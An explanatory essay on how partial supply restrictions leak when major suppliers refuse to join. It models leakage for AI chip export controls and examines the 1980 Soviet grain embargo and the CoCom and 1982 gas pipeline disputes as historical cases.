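# How far restrictions on chips and computing power hold when major suppliers refuse to join

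## What a partial supply restriction is and how leakage is counted

A supply restriction is a rule under which sellers or their governments refuse to provide a good or service to specified buyers, countries or uses. Embargoes on grain, oil and arms are familiar examples. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, and similar limits cover the machines that make these chips. Some AI safety researchers have proposed supply restrictions against AI developers, or whole states, that break safety rules.

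Restrictions on chips and computing power are almost always partial. The suppliers that apply a restriction are the coalition, whether or not they have a formal agreement, and the country, company or developer they refuse to supply is the target. A dissenting supplier is a seller or government that could provide the good or a substitute but will not apply the restriction in full. Backfilling is when a dissenting supplier sells the target what the coalition withholds. Diversion is when coalition goods reach the target against the rules, usually through a third country. The leakage rate is the share of the withheld supply that the target replaces through backfilling, diversion or any other source, so 0% means it has replaced none of that supply and 100% means it has replaced all of it.

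Computing power is easier to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Production is also concentrated in very few firms, though the number varies by stage of production.

### The supply chain and who holds it

The first stage of chip supply is design, which Nvidia, an American company, dominates. The industry commonly measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for five large designers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000, and China's Huawei 132,000, a little under 3% of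 the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI Chip Sales* that the same five firms account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

Nvidia designs chips but doesn't own a factory to make them. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes them using lithography machines, which print the circuits with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer features than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how states might enforce AI agreements.

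The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes many less advanced chips for televisions and laptops. For the most advanced AI chips alone, the UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share at about 90%.

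An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), South Korea's SK hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). These shares can shift fast, as SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier. The much larger market for ordinary working memory, called DRAM, has a fourth sizable producer, China's CXMT, which had 9% of revenue in the third quarter according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT has no visible share in the high-bandwidth memory figures.

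Packaging joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC also dominates this step, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, its CoWoS process currently has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owners can rent out this capacity, so a target that cannot import chips may still get remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network.

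A chokepoint is a stage with one or very few suppliers and no quick substitute. EUV lithography is the clearest case, and high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging come close. The percentages at different stages can't be meaningfully multiplied together because some measure revenue and others computing capacity, but they do show which countries the suppliers are based in. American firms lead in design and data centres, at the two ends of the chain. The stages in between depend on one Dutch company, one Taiwanese company and two South Korean companies, which together take 83% of high-bandwidth memory revenue. The US government can control the two ends through ordinary domestic law. To control the middle, it needs either foreign consent or the foreign direct product rule, a US rule that applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

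### Three kinds of dissent

If a government declines to legislate, its companies can lawfully keep selling. A single government decision can therefore put a whole national industry outside the coalition or bring it back in. The leading example in chips is the Dutch government's dispute with Washington over ASML's machines.

Company dissent works differently because the company is inside the coalition and obeys the text of the rule. It sells the best product the rule allows and lobbies for the limit to rise. A chip that falls just under the limit is a weaker substitute for the withheld one, so selling it counts as backfilling. Successful lobbying takes the better chip off the list of withheld goods, a change the leakage rate doesn't measure. A restriction may then show a low leakage rate because it no longer withholds very much. Nvidia's exports to China have gone through both phases. Epoch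 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes a pause in official exports after controls tightened on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, followed by preparations to export the more advanced H200.

Rival producers outside the coalition, such as Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, never had a restriction to dissent from. They gain from the restriction because it removes their competitors from the target's market, and diplomacy has little to offer them. The coalition can instead withhold the inputs they need. Of the three kinds of dissent, only this one tends to grow because of the restriction, so the time horizon matters as much as the starting shares.

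### The shortfall

Take a good whose units are interchangeable, like barrels of one grade of oil. Let D be the target's demand, Q the whole output of the dissenting suppliers, and R the quantity of coalition goods diverted to the target. The most the target can obtain is Q + R, and so

shortfall = max(0, D − Q − R).

The "max" is there because a target with more on offer than it needs has a shortfall of zero and not a negative one.

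The formula counts the dissenters' whole output, even though the target may have bought only a little of it before. This rests on the strong assumption that the dissenters redirect all their sales to the target and the coalition supplies the customers they abandon. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, and everyone except the target ends up with as much as before.

Suppose world output is 100 units, of which the dissenters make 20 and the coalition 80. The target needs 30, and until now it has bought 24 from the coalition and 6 from the dissenters, who sold their other 14 elsewhere. When the coalition stops selling to the target, the dissenters redirect those 14 units to it, and the buyers who lose them turn to the coalition, which has 24 units to spare. The target now has 20 units and is short by 10. It has replaced 14 of the 24 withheld units, so the leakage rate is 14/24, or 58%. The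 coalition is left with 10 units it cannot sell, the same amount the target lacks. These two quantities are always equal in the model as long as total demand elsewhere doesn't change, so a restriction deprives the target only to the extent that coalition members leave goods unsold.

If 5% of the coalition's output leaks through middlemen, then R is 4 and the shortfall drops to 6. The table lists these cases alongside three others.

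| Target needs | Bought from coalition before | Dissenters now sell it | Diverted | Short by | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 24 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 58% |
| 30 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 75% |
| 30 | 24 | 13 | 0 | 17 | 29% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

If a coalition controls 80 of the 100 units the world produces, a small target that needs 15 loses nothing, because it can buy them from the 20 produced outside the coalition. The coalition's market share alone is therefore a poor guide to a restriction's effect, which also depends on how the outside supply compares with the target's needs.

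In the fourth case, the dissenters redirect only half of the sales they used to make elsewhere, perhaps because they have contracts to honour, and the shortfall rises from 10 to 17. Any such friction helps the coalition by increasing the shortfall, so the formula gives the smallest shortfall consistent with a given Q and R.

In the last case, the target already bought everything the dissenters made, so when the coalition withdraws its 10 units, no supplier is left to replace them and leakage is zero. Yet the target is short by the same 10 units as the one with 58% leakage. Because leakage = 1 − shortfall/withheld supply, a leakage rate quoted without the quantity withheld can make a weak restriction look strong, or a strong one look weak.

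### How long the gap lasts

Dissenters can expand. If their output grows at a yearly rate g and the target's demand at a rate d, then after t years they make Q(1+g)^t and the target wants D(1+d)^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which the gap closes when there is no diversion:

t = ln(D/Q) / ln((1+g)/(1+d)).

If D is 30, Q is 20, output grows 20% a year and demand grows 10%, the gap closes in 4.7 years. Diversion shortens this to 3.0 years if the 4 diverted units grow at the same rate as demand, because the dissenters then have to cover only 26 of the original 30 units. If g is no greater than d, the gap never closes.

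These growth rates are low for AI. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a target's demand grew that fast, a rival producer that tripled its output every year would still fall further behind, while one that quadrupled it would close the gap in the example in about two years. Whether and when the gap closes is very sensitive to the ratio of the two growth rates, so knowing only one of them is almost no help in predicting it.

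CXMT shows how such a headline can mislead. Its revenue rose 716% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), but revenue was soaring across the whole industry, so its share of the DRAM market only about doubled, to 7%, which is still very quick for one year. China can also gain ground at one stage of the supply chain while losing it at another. In contract chipmaking, the combined share of its three largest foundries fell from about 9.7% in 2022 to 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The foundries had added a lot of capacity for older chips, while most new demand was for advanced ones.

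### The scarcest stage sets the limit

When a product is made in several stages, the dissenters cannot finish more of it than their scarcest stage allows. If we measure each stage's capacity by the number of finished chips it can support, Q is the smallest of those numbers.

A small supplier at a chokepoint can matter more than a large one elsewhere. In the earlier example, the target needs 30 units and the dissenters can design, fabricate and package 20. Suppose the dissenters have relied on the coalition for memory, and their own supply is enough for only 8 units. If the coalition withholds memory too, Q falls to 8, the target is short by 22, and leakage drops from 58% to 8%. If a memory maker with capacity for 12 units then leaves the coalition, Q returns to 20. If a foundry with capacity for 50 units leaves instead, Q stays at 8 because there is no memory for the extra processors.

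A coalition needs almost complete control of only one stage of the supply chain, but whoever supplies that stage can block the restriction by refusing to join. At stages where the target already has plenty, the coalition can tolerate many suppliers who refuse. Diversion also matters most at the scarcest stage. When memory is the scarcest item, each smuggled set lets the target complete one more chip, and memory is easier to hide than a rack of servers.

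Cutting off memory reduces chip output as soon as stocks run down, because each new chip uses some. Lithography machines already in the factory keep working after a cut-off, so withholding new ones does little to Q this year and mainly lowers g, the rate at which the dissenters can expand. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of ways to control chips, Ansari (2026) argues that the leverage of export controls depends on how concentrated manufacturing remains, and that the window for using them is narrowing.

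### When diversion pays

The worked example set diversion at 5% of coalition output, but R is really the outcome of many private decisions. A middleman gains from moving a unit to the target when

price in the target − price outside > handling cost + (chance of being caught × penalty).

Handling cost covers freight, false paperwork and commissions for everyone along the route. The penalty includes fines, the value of seized goods and, for a regular dealer, the loss of future supply. In a hypothetical case, a chip sells for $10,000 more in the target country, handling costs $3,000, and the dealer has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $50,000. The trade then costs $8,000 on average, leaving a profit of $2,000. If the chance of detection rises to 15%, the average cost becomes $10,500, which is enough to stop the trade.

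The price gap, however, widens as the target's shortfall grows, so a restriction that works creates the reward for evading it. Diversion rises until the gap no longer covers the cost of smuggling. Backfilling narrows the gap. A target that can buy all it needs from dissenters pays no premium, which leaves smugglers no incentive. Adding separate estimates of backfilling and diversion can therefore mislead, because closing off one raises the return on the other. The leakage rate also leaves out the price the target pays, so it understates the harm to a country that replaces 75% of its lost supply at twice the old price.

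Enforcement works by raising the chance of being caught, which is hard to do for chips. Export controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to detect its passage through third countries, but Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide neither ability. Requiring a renewed licence for a chip to keep working would change the other side of the inequality, by making diverted chips worth less to the buyer. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms need 18 months to 4 years of development and a further 4 years to spread widely enough. The total, 5.5 to 8 years, is longer than the 4.7 years in which the example's gap closes.

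R is hard to measure after the fact for a related reason. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Diversion of 5% of the world's chips would be about 1 million, less than a third of that remainder. This isn't evidence that so much diversion has occurred, but ownership data cannot rule it out, so any leakage rate for chips deserves a wide margin of error.

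### Where chips depart from the model

AI chips are far less interchangeable than barrels of oil. Much AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform, and a developer who switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retest code before the new hardware is of much use. This lock-in limits leakage at first, but the target has to do most of that work only once. After that, the dissenting supplier's chips can replace the coalition's more easily, and the customer may not return to coalition suppliers even if the restriction ends.

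Leakage estimates also need to account for differences in chip quality. Conversions to H100-equivalents use a chip's maximum rated speed on one type of calculation, and Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI warns that this comparison may not reflect performance in real use. Adjusting for quality is easy in principle. If a dissenter's unit does 60% of the work of a coalition unit, the 14 redirected units in the example replace only 8.4 of the 24 withheld, so leakage is 35% rather than the 58% given by a simple count of units. But it is hard to know whether the right figure is 60% or 90%, and it probably varies with the task. Buyers can also make up for weak chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity and engineering.

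Long contracts also weaken the assumption that suppliers can redirect their sales. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* adds that these contracts tie up more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that Samsung has effectively sold out its high-bandwidth memory for 2027. Such a supplier could not redirect its whole output to a target at short notice, even if its government allowed it.

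A sold-out market also gives coalition members less reason to break ranks. In the worked example, they were left with 10 unsold units, which they would be tempted to sell to the target. In the memory market of 2026, other customers would buy those units at once, so refusing to supply the target costs a seller very little. But the shortage also makes it harder for the coalition to supply the dissenters' former customers, who may then compete with the target for the dissenters' goods. Herald Business reports that Apple has lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use memory chips from CXMT. Any chips CXMT sold to Apple would be unavailable to buyers in China.

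It is unclear how binding the contracts are. Neither Korean company has disclosed the terms, and both state in their quarterly reports that volumes and delivery dates can change with customer demand, as Korea JoongAng Daily notes. Nvidia has told US regulators that it can cancel or reschedule some of its supply commitments before it places formal orders. If the memory boom ended, sellers would have spare capacity again and a much stronger reason to look for customers among the restricted buyers.

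## The 1980 grain embargo against the Soviet Union

On 4 January 1980, days after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter suspended most American grain sales to the country. The Soviet Union seemed vulnerable to such a measure. Since the early 1970s, it had bought large amounts of grain abroad to feed more livestock and raise meat consumption. In the year to June 1979, 74% of those imports came from the United States, according to *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Soviet harvest then failed in 1979, making imports more urgent than usual.

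### What Carter withheld

A five-year agreement with the United States required the Soviet Union to buy at least 6 million metric tons of American wheat and corn a year and let it buy 2 million more without American permission. In October 1979 the United States had given permission for a total of 25 million tons over the following twelve months. Carter withdrew permission for the 17 million tons above the agreement's limit but kept shipping the other 8 million. He also stopped shipments of about 1.1 million tons of soybeans and soybean products, which are used as feed. *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the 8-million-ton exemption undermined the whole measure.

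Carter told Congress that the embargo would sharply reduce Soviet feed supplies, force farmers to slaughter animals they could not feed, and eventually cut meat production. The GAO notes that he assumed the Soviet Union could not replace the American grain. He said the other big exporters had indicated they would largely cooperate.

### What the other exporters promised and did

Officials from Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community met American officials in Washington on 12 January. None agreed to cut existing sales, according to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), an intelligence assessment written a year into the embargo. They said only that they would not replace the missing American grain, directly or indirectly. In return, the United States promised not to expand its sales in their traditional markets.

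Nobody at the meeting set tonnages. When American diplomats later asked for ceilings, Australia, Canada and the Community would commit only to "traditional or historic levels". The CIA found that this came to mean at least as much as they had sold in any earlier year. Officials at the US Department of Agriculture gave the GAO a more favorable account. The three suppliers shipped 1.8 million tons more than planned in the year to June 1980, which the officials attributed to contracts that let the quantity vary by 5% or 10% and to cargoes sold before the suspension without a named destination. On that account the three governments kept their promise, although it was loosely worded.

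Argentina refused outright to join the embargo. Its military government was already at odds with the Carter administration over human rights, and the Soviet Union, which had just lost its main supplier, was offering premium prices. Argentina's corn and soybean harvest came in April, in time to meet the demand. American officials told the GAO that private traders made the extra sales and that the Argentine government had not encouraged them, but the government did not stop them either.

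The CIA mentions "high premiums" on non-American grain but gives no figure. The Soviet Union could afford to pay them. The price of Saudi crude oil, the usual benchmark, rose from $13 a barrel in 1979 to $29 in 1980 (Zeimetz 1991, *USSR Agricultural Trade*). Energy exports brought in more than half of Soviet hard currency in the first half of the 1980s.

### How much the Soviet Union replaced

The CIA counted imports over the grain agreement's year, from October to September. Its figures, in millions of tons, compare what each supplier shipped with what analysts had expected before the embargo. The last column is a forecast from early 1981 that assumes the embargo continues.

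| Supplier | 1978/79 | 1979/80, expected | 1979/80, actual | 1980/81, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 1.6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Canada | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Australia | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| European Community | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Others | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Total | 20.3 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |

In the first year of the embargo, the Soviet Union imported 8.4 million tons less grain than expected. It had therefore replaced 8.6 million of the 17 million tons withheld, a leakage rate of 51%. Its total imports were still more than a third higher than the year before.

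Department of Agriculture estimates for July 1979 to June 1980 show almost the same replacement rate. In that period the United States withheld 12 million tons of grain and other countries replaced 5.7 million, or 48%. The Soviet shortfall was smaller, at about 6 million tons, because the period includes three months of heavy American shipments before the embargo began.

Both estimates depend on a guess about how much grain the Soviet Union would have bought without the embargo. When Carter acted, it had signed contracts for about 22 million of the 25 million tons of American grain on offer. If it would have stopped at 22 million, and bought as much elsewhere as the CIA expected, the shortfall drops to about 4.5 million tons and the leakage rate rises to about two-thirds. The CIA had good grounds for using the full 25 million, since Soviet officials had indicated in October that they would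 take everything the Americans offered.

In January 1980 American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could replace 12 to 15 million tons if the other exporters ignored the embargo, and 6 to 9 million if they cooperated. The amount actually replaced was near the top of the second range, which suggests that even vague promises kept some grain off the market. Congestion at Soviet ports is another explanation for the shortfall. Argentina's shallow harbours could not take the big ships that loaded in the United States, so moving the same amount of grain took roughly twice as many vessels. The average cargo arriving at Soviet grain ports fell from about 31,000 tons before the embargo to 18,000 in 1980, and ships took nearly three days longer to turn around. The CIA doubted that the ports could have handled much more than they did, even if more grain had been for sale. Congestion therefore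 accounted for some of the 49% that the Soviet Union failed to replace, and the embargo had made it worse by forcing a change of suppliers.

Smuggling played little part in replacing the embargoed grain. The CIA estimated that 500,000 tons of American grain might have reached the Soviet Union through Romania and northern European ports, about 6% of the amount replaced. The US agriculture secretary had expected 3 million tons. American investigators looked into 15 alleged cases and had proved none by the end of 1980, though this is weak evidence because grain is hard to trace after it is unloaded at a foreign port. The low estimate is still plausible, because Argentina was selling openly and Soviet buyers had little need for middlemen.

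### The second year and the reshuffling of trade

The limited cooperation from other exporters soon weakened. Canada shipped more grain to the Soviet Union in the first five months of the 1980–81 marketing year than in the entire previous year. Canadian and Australian officials also resented that the United States had signed a grain agreement with China, which they considered one of their traditional markets. By early 1981 only Australia and the European Community were still holding their sales at the previous year's level, and both planned to review the policy. The CIA now expected the Soviet Union to import about 34 million tons, the most its ports could handle, whether or not the embargo continued.

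Argentina's shipments to the Soviet Union rose from 1.6 million tons to 6 million and then to a forecast 10 million. Unless Argentina's harvests grew by as much, the extra grain had to come from what it would have sold to other customers, and American exporters had grain to sell them. Consistent with this, total American agricultural exports reached a record in 1980 despite the suspension. The USDA's main study of the episode, the Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), concluded that the embargo barely changed the volume of American or world trade but did change who sold to whom.

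### Soviet meat and American money

The Soviet Union drew down its grain reserves, and livestock feed fell by about 2%. Feed would have fallen by about 8% if livestock had borne the whole 8.4-million-ton shortfall. The CIA put meat production in 1980 at 15.1 million tons, 3% lower than in 1979. It had expected no change without the embargo. Record meat imports of about 700,000 tons kept meat consumption steady at 58 kilograms a person. Farmers did not slaughter their herds, although Carter had predicted they would. The Soviet Union replaced all of the missing soybeans with imports from other countries.

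By the autumn of 1980 the Soviet grain stockpile was very low and a second harvest had failed, so an embargo that other exporters supported could have done far more damage in its second year than in its first. But by then those exporters were selling the Soviet Union as much grain as it could unload.

The price of corn in Chicago fell from $2.62 a bushel to $2.30 in the first week of the embargo. By early February, wheat was back above its pre-embargo price and corn had almost recovered. Both prices then stalled until May, when they began to rise again, partly because of a drought. The GAO could not isolate the embargo's effect on prices because so many other factors were also affecting them.

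The cost to taxpayers is clearer. To protect farmers, the government took over exporters' cancelled Soviet contracts for about $2.4 billion, paid about $163 million more to postpone deliveries, and resold the contracts for about $2.1 billion, for a provisional loss of $475 million. It also bought 8.3 million tons of corn and wheat from farmers and grain elevators for $978 million, often paying well above the market price. The USDA Economic Research Service judged that these measures more than offset the immediate damage to farmers.

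The domestic response to the embargo may have done harm later. The government had also raised its loan rates, which act as a guaranteed minimum price for American crops. Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* reports economists' view that these rates helped foreign growers expand until Congress lowered them in 1985. In *Carol Bookins on The Embargo Study*, Bookins similarly faults the 1986 study for neglecting the long-term damage from the domestic response, which she thinks matters more than the usual complaint that the United States lost its reputation as a reliable supplier.

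That complaint also has some merit. The American share of Soviet grain imports fell from 75% to 30% in one year. Zeimetz (1987), in *Effects On The USSR Of The 1980 U.S. Embargo On Agricultural Exports*, attributes the immediate loss to the embargo but much of the later weakness to price and competition among exporters. The effects of the 1980 embargo are also hard to separate from those of the three times the United States interrupted farm exports between 1973 and 1975, and farmdoc daily (2018) argues that the four episodes together probably did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

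Ronald Reagan had promised during the 1980 campaign to end the embargo, and he lifted it on 24 April 1981. His Department of Agriculture told the GAO that the administration strongly opposed export controls that unfairly burdened one part of the economy, and that the embargo seemed to have achieved very little of its purpose. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the CIA found virtually no enthusiasm among grain exporters abroad for another embargo.

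### Whether it worked

Within months, critics were calling the embargo a failure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why grain embargoes never work* (1980) argued that it had merely inconvenienced the Soviet Union while American farmers, grain companies and taxpayers paid for it. The Department of Agriculture called the effect minimal, but the State Department called it significant, citing an import shortfall of 8 to 9 million tons in the agreement year, higher import prices, congested ports and a poorer mix of feed. Their import figures cover different periods but are compatible. The departments disagreed mainly over whether to judge the embargo by the drop in Soviet grain imports or by the drop in meat available to Soviet citizens.

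*The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*, in The Christian Science Monitor, also defends the embargo, reporting that the average slaughter weight of Soviet cattle fell by 5% and that of pigs by 8% between 1978 and 1980. The embargo can account for only part of these losses, because the period also includes the disastrous harvest of 1979. Zeimetz found little short-term effect on the livestock sector, but she counts the embargo, along with a shortage of hard currency, among several reasons the Soviet government later reconsidered its growing dependence on imported grain.

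Defenders can also argue that the embargo was never only about feed. Department of Agriculture officials told the GAO that the suspension was a message that the Soviet Union could not commit aggression and expect normal trade to continue. On this view, the expense to American taxpayers counts in the embargo's favour because it made the message more believable. The argument is hard to test because, although Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, nobody can know what the Soviet government would have done later if Carter had allowed the grain sales. Judged by Carter's own forecast to Congress, which was about feed and meat, the embargo mostly failed.

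### Why grain was easy to replace

The Soviet Union bought replacement grain from many countries. Argentina, Canada and Australia supplied about three-quarters of it, and the rest came from smaller suppliers, including Sweden, Thailand and countries in Eastern Europe. Persuading any one of these smaller suppliers to stop would have had almost no effect.

Grain is also a standard good, so Soviet farms could feed their animals Argentine corn as readily as American corn, with no new equipment. An inspector cannot tell one country's grain from another's by eye. The CIA's *Grain Embargoes* (1982) adds that the secrecy of the international grain trade gave buyers ample opportunity to get around a ban.

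Finally, farmers harvest grain every year, and the harvests in the northern and southern hemispheres fall months apart, so the Soviet Union had to wait only until April for Argentina's crop. Farmers who saw high prices that spring could plant more for the following season without needing anything new from the United States.

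## CoCom and the 1982 gas pipeline dispute

Many countries grow grain, but during the Cold War nearly all advanced machinery came from the United States, Western Europe and Japan. Their governments limited sales of this machinery to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994, while the grain embargo lasted less than sixteen months. CoCom's members argued throughout about how much to withhold.

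### A committee without a treaty

The United States, Britain and France planned CoCom in secret talks and then brought in other allies. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubts that the members ever signed a written agreement. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan. Members had no legal duty to obey the committee, and it could not punish anyone. Each government issued its own export licences and prosecuted its own firms.

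CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it covered "dual-use" goods, civilian products with military uses, such as jet engines and machine tools. Members embargoed some completely and allowed others only in limited quantities. They sold a third group freely but had to monitor how buyers used the goods and report the sales to CoCom.

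A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could request an exception for that one sale. Representatives met in Paris every week to consider the requests, and a single objection was enough to block a request. In 1977 members submitted 1,087 requests. CoCom approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending when the figures were compiled. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests, yet its firms accounted for 43% of the approved ones, largely because they led the world in computers.

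The low rejection rate doesn't prove that the controls were loose, because firms had little reason to apply for exceptions they didn't expect to get. Governments also settled some of the hardest cases privately. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier fighter jets to China, it bypassed the committee and approached other governments at a high level.

A government that lost a vote could still make the sale by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. In the early years, American aid gave them a strong reason to comply. The United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in 1949, when the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade had grown to about $2.5 billion and aid had fallen to $2 billion. Under a US law, the Battle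 Act, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc risked losing American aid, but no president ever ended aid for that reason.

Members stayed after the aid declined because they agreed about weapons and because the committee also restrained their competitors. Some West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without it. French and German officials added that companies, for purely commercial reasons, watched their foreign rivals for illegal sales. The United States remained the strictest member. Every member could veto changes to the lists, but Michael Mastanduno argued in *Economic Containment*, his 1992 book on CoCom, that in practice the United States held the veto (described in Mansfield's 1995 review, *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions*).

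Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom because they were neutral, although both could supply some of the goods it restricted. They cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably, and neither wanted a sale to cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members.

### Britain and the China differential

During the Korean War, the allies set up a China Committee, which restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, a gap called the China differential. The gap became harder to defend after the war ended and CoCom cut its main embargo list from 285 items in January 1952 to 170 in August 1954. The Soviet Union, then China's ally, could now buy goods that China could not and pass them on.

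Members soon used the exceptions procedure to get around the differential. Kalijarvi reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Japan wanted relief on eleven items, especially wooden fishing boats and vehicle parts. According to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*, American officials were ready to support an exception for the boats but planned to choose the time to tell the Japanese so that the United States would get the most in return.

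On 30 May 1957, after three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament that Britain would use the same export control lists for China and the Soviet bloc. An opposition member replied that the talks had really lasted more than three years. Lloyd said he expected most of the committee's other members to follow Britain, though they had not yet made their positions clear, according to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record. The stricter controls on China, known as the China differential, ended that year, and the China Committee stopped operating separately. The United States kept its total embargo on China until 1971.

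This dissent was limited, because Britain still refused to export to China anything that CoCom embargoed for the Soviet bloc. The American paper had estimated that ending the differential would increase exports to China only very slightly. But the dispute had damaged relations among the allies. According to a meeting record held by ICAAD, an advocacy group, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later reminded colleagues of the bitterness it had caused. He warned that an isolated American position would endanger relations with NATO allies, and argued for a more liberal trade policy than his colleagues had proposed. CoCom's embargo list fell from 181 items to 118 between March and July 1958.

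### The pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 5,700-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. It expected the gas to earn about $5 billion a year in hard currency by the early 1990s, after loan repayments, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982). West European governments wanted a cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil, and hoped Soviet equipment orders would reduce unemployment.

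Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and, from 30 December, banned American sales of equipment and technical data for refining and transporting its oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors (Congressional Research Service, 1982), the spinning parts at the core of the compressors that European firms were due to supply for the pipeline. France and West Germany reaffirmed that they would go ahead, though doing so remained more controversial in Italy.

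The rotors were a chokepoint because AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy all had Soviet contracts and General Electric licences but could not make rotors themselves. Only another licensee, France's Alsthom-Atlantique, had the necessary plant, and it had agreed with General Electric not to sell to third countries, according to a second Congressional Research Service paper. If Alsthom kept to that agreement, the three firms could finish compressors only until their stocks of American rotors ran out.

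US Commerce Department specialists argued that the December ban would have to be broader to block or delay the pipeline. According to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, they proposed extending it to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign products based on American technology. Reagan did both in June 1982. Today's foreign direct product rule for chips works similarly.

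The European governments ordered their companies to honour the contracts. Dresser France, a subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries, therefore faced contradictory orders from Paris and Washington. It held back its compressors for three days while diplomats looked for a compromise, then shipped them on the freighter *Borodine*. The United States responded with a temporary order denying Dresser France access to American exports, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. On 23 August, Dresser sued to stop the penalties, according to Judge Green's order.

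On 9 September, six British turbines with General Electric rotors and blades left Glasgow for the pipeline, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Reports at the time suggested that the United States would impose narrower penalties on John Brown than it had first threatened. The Commerce Department eventually issued denial orders against firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany. A British minister called the American measures unacceptable, objecting that they interfered with existing contracts and extended American law abroad, according to Hansard's *United States of America sanctions*.

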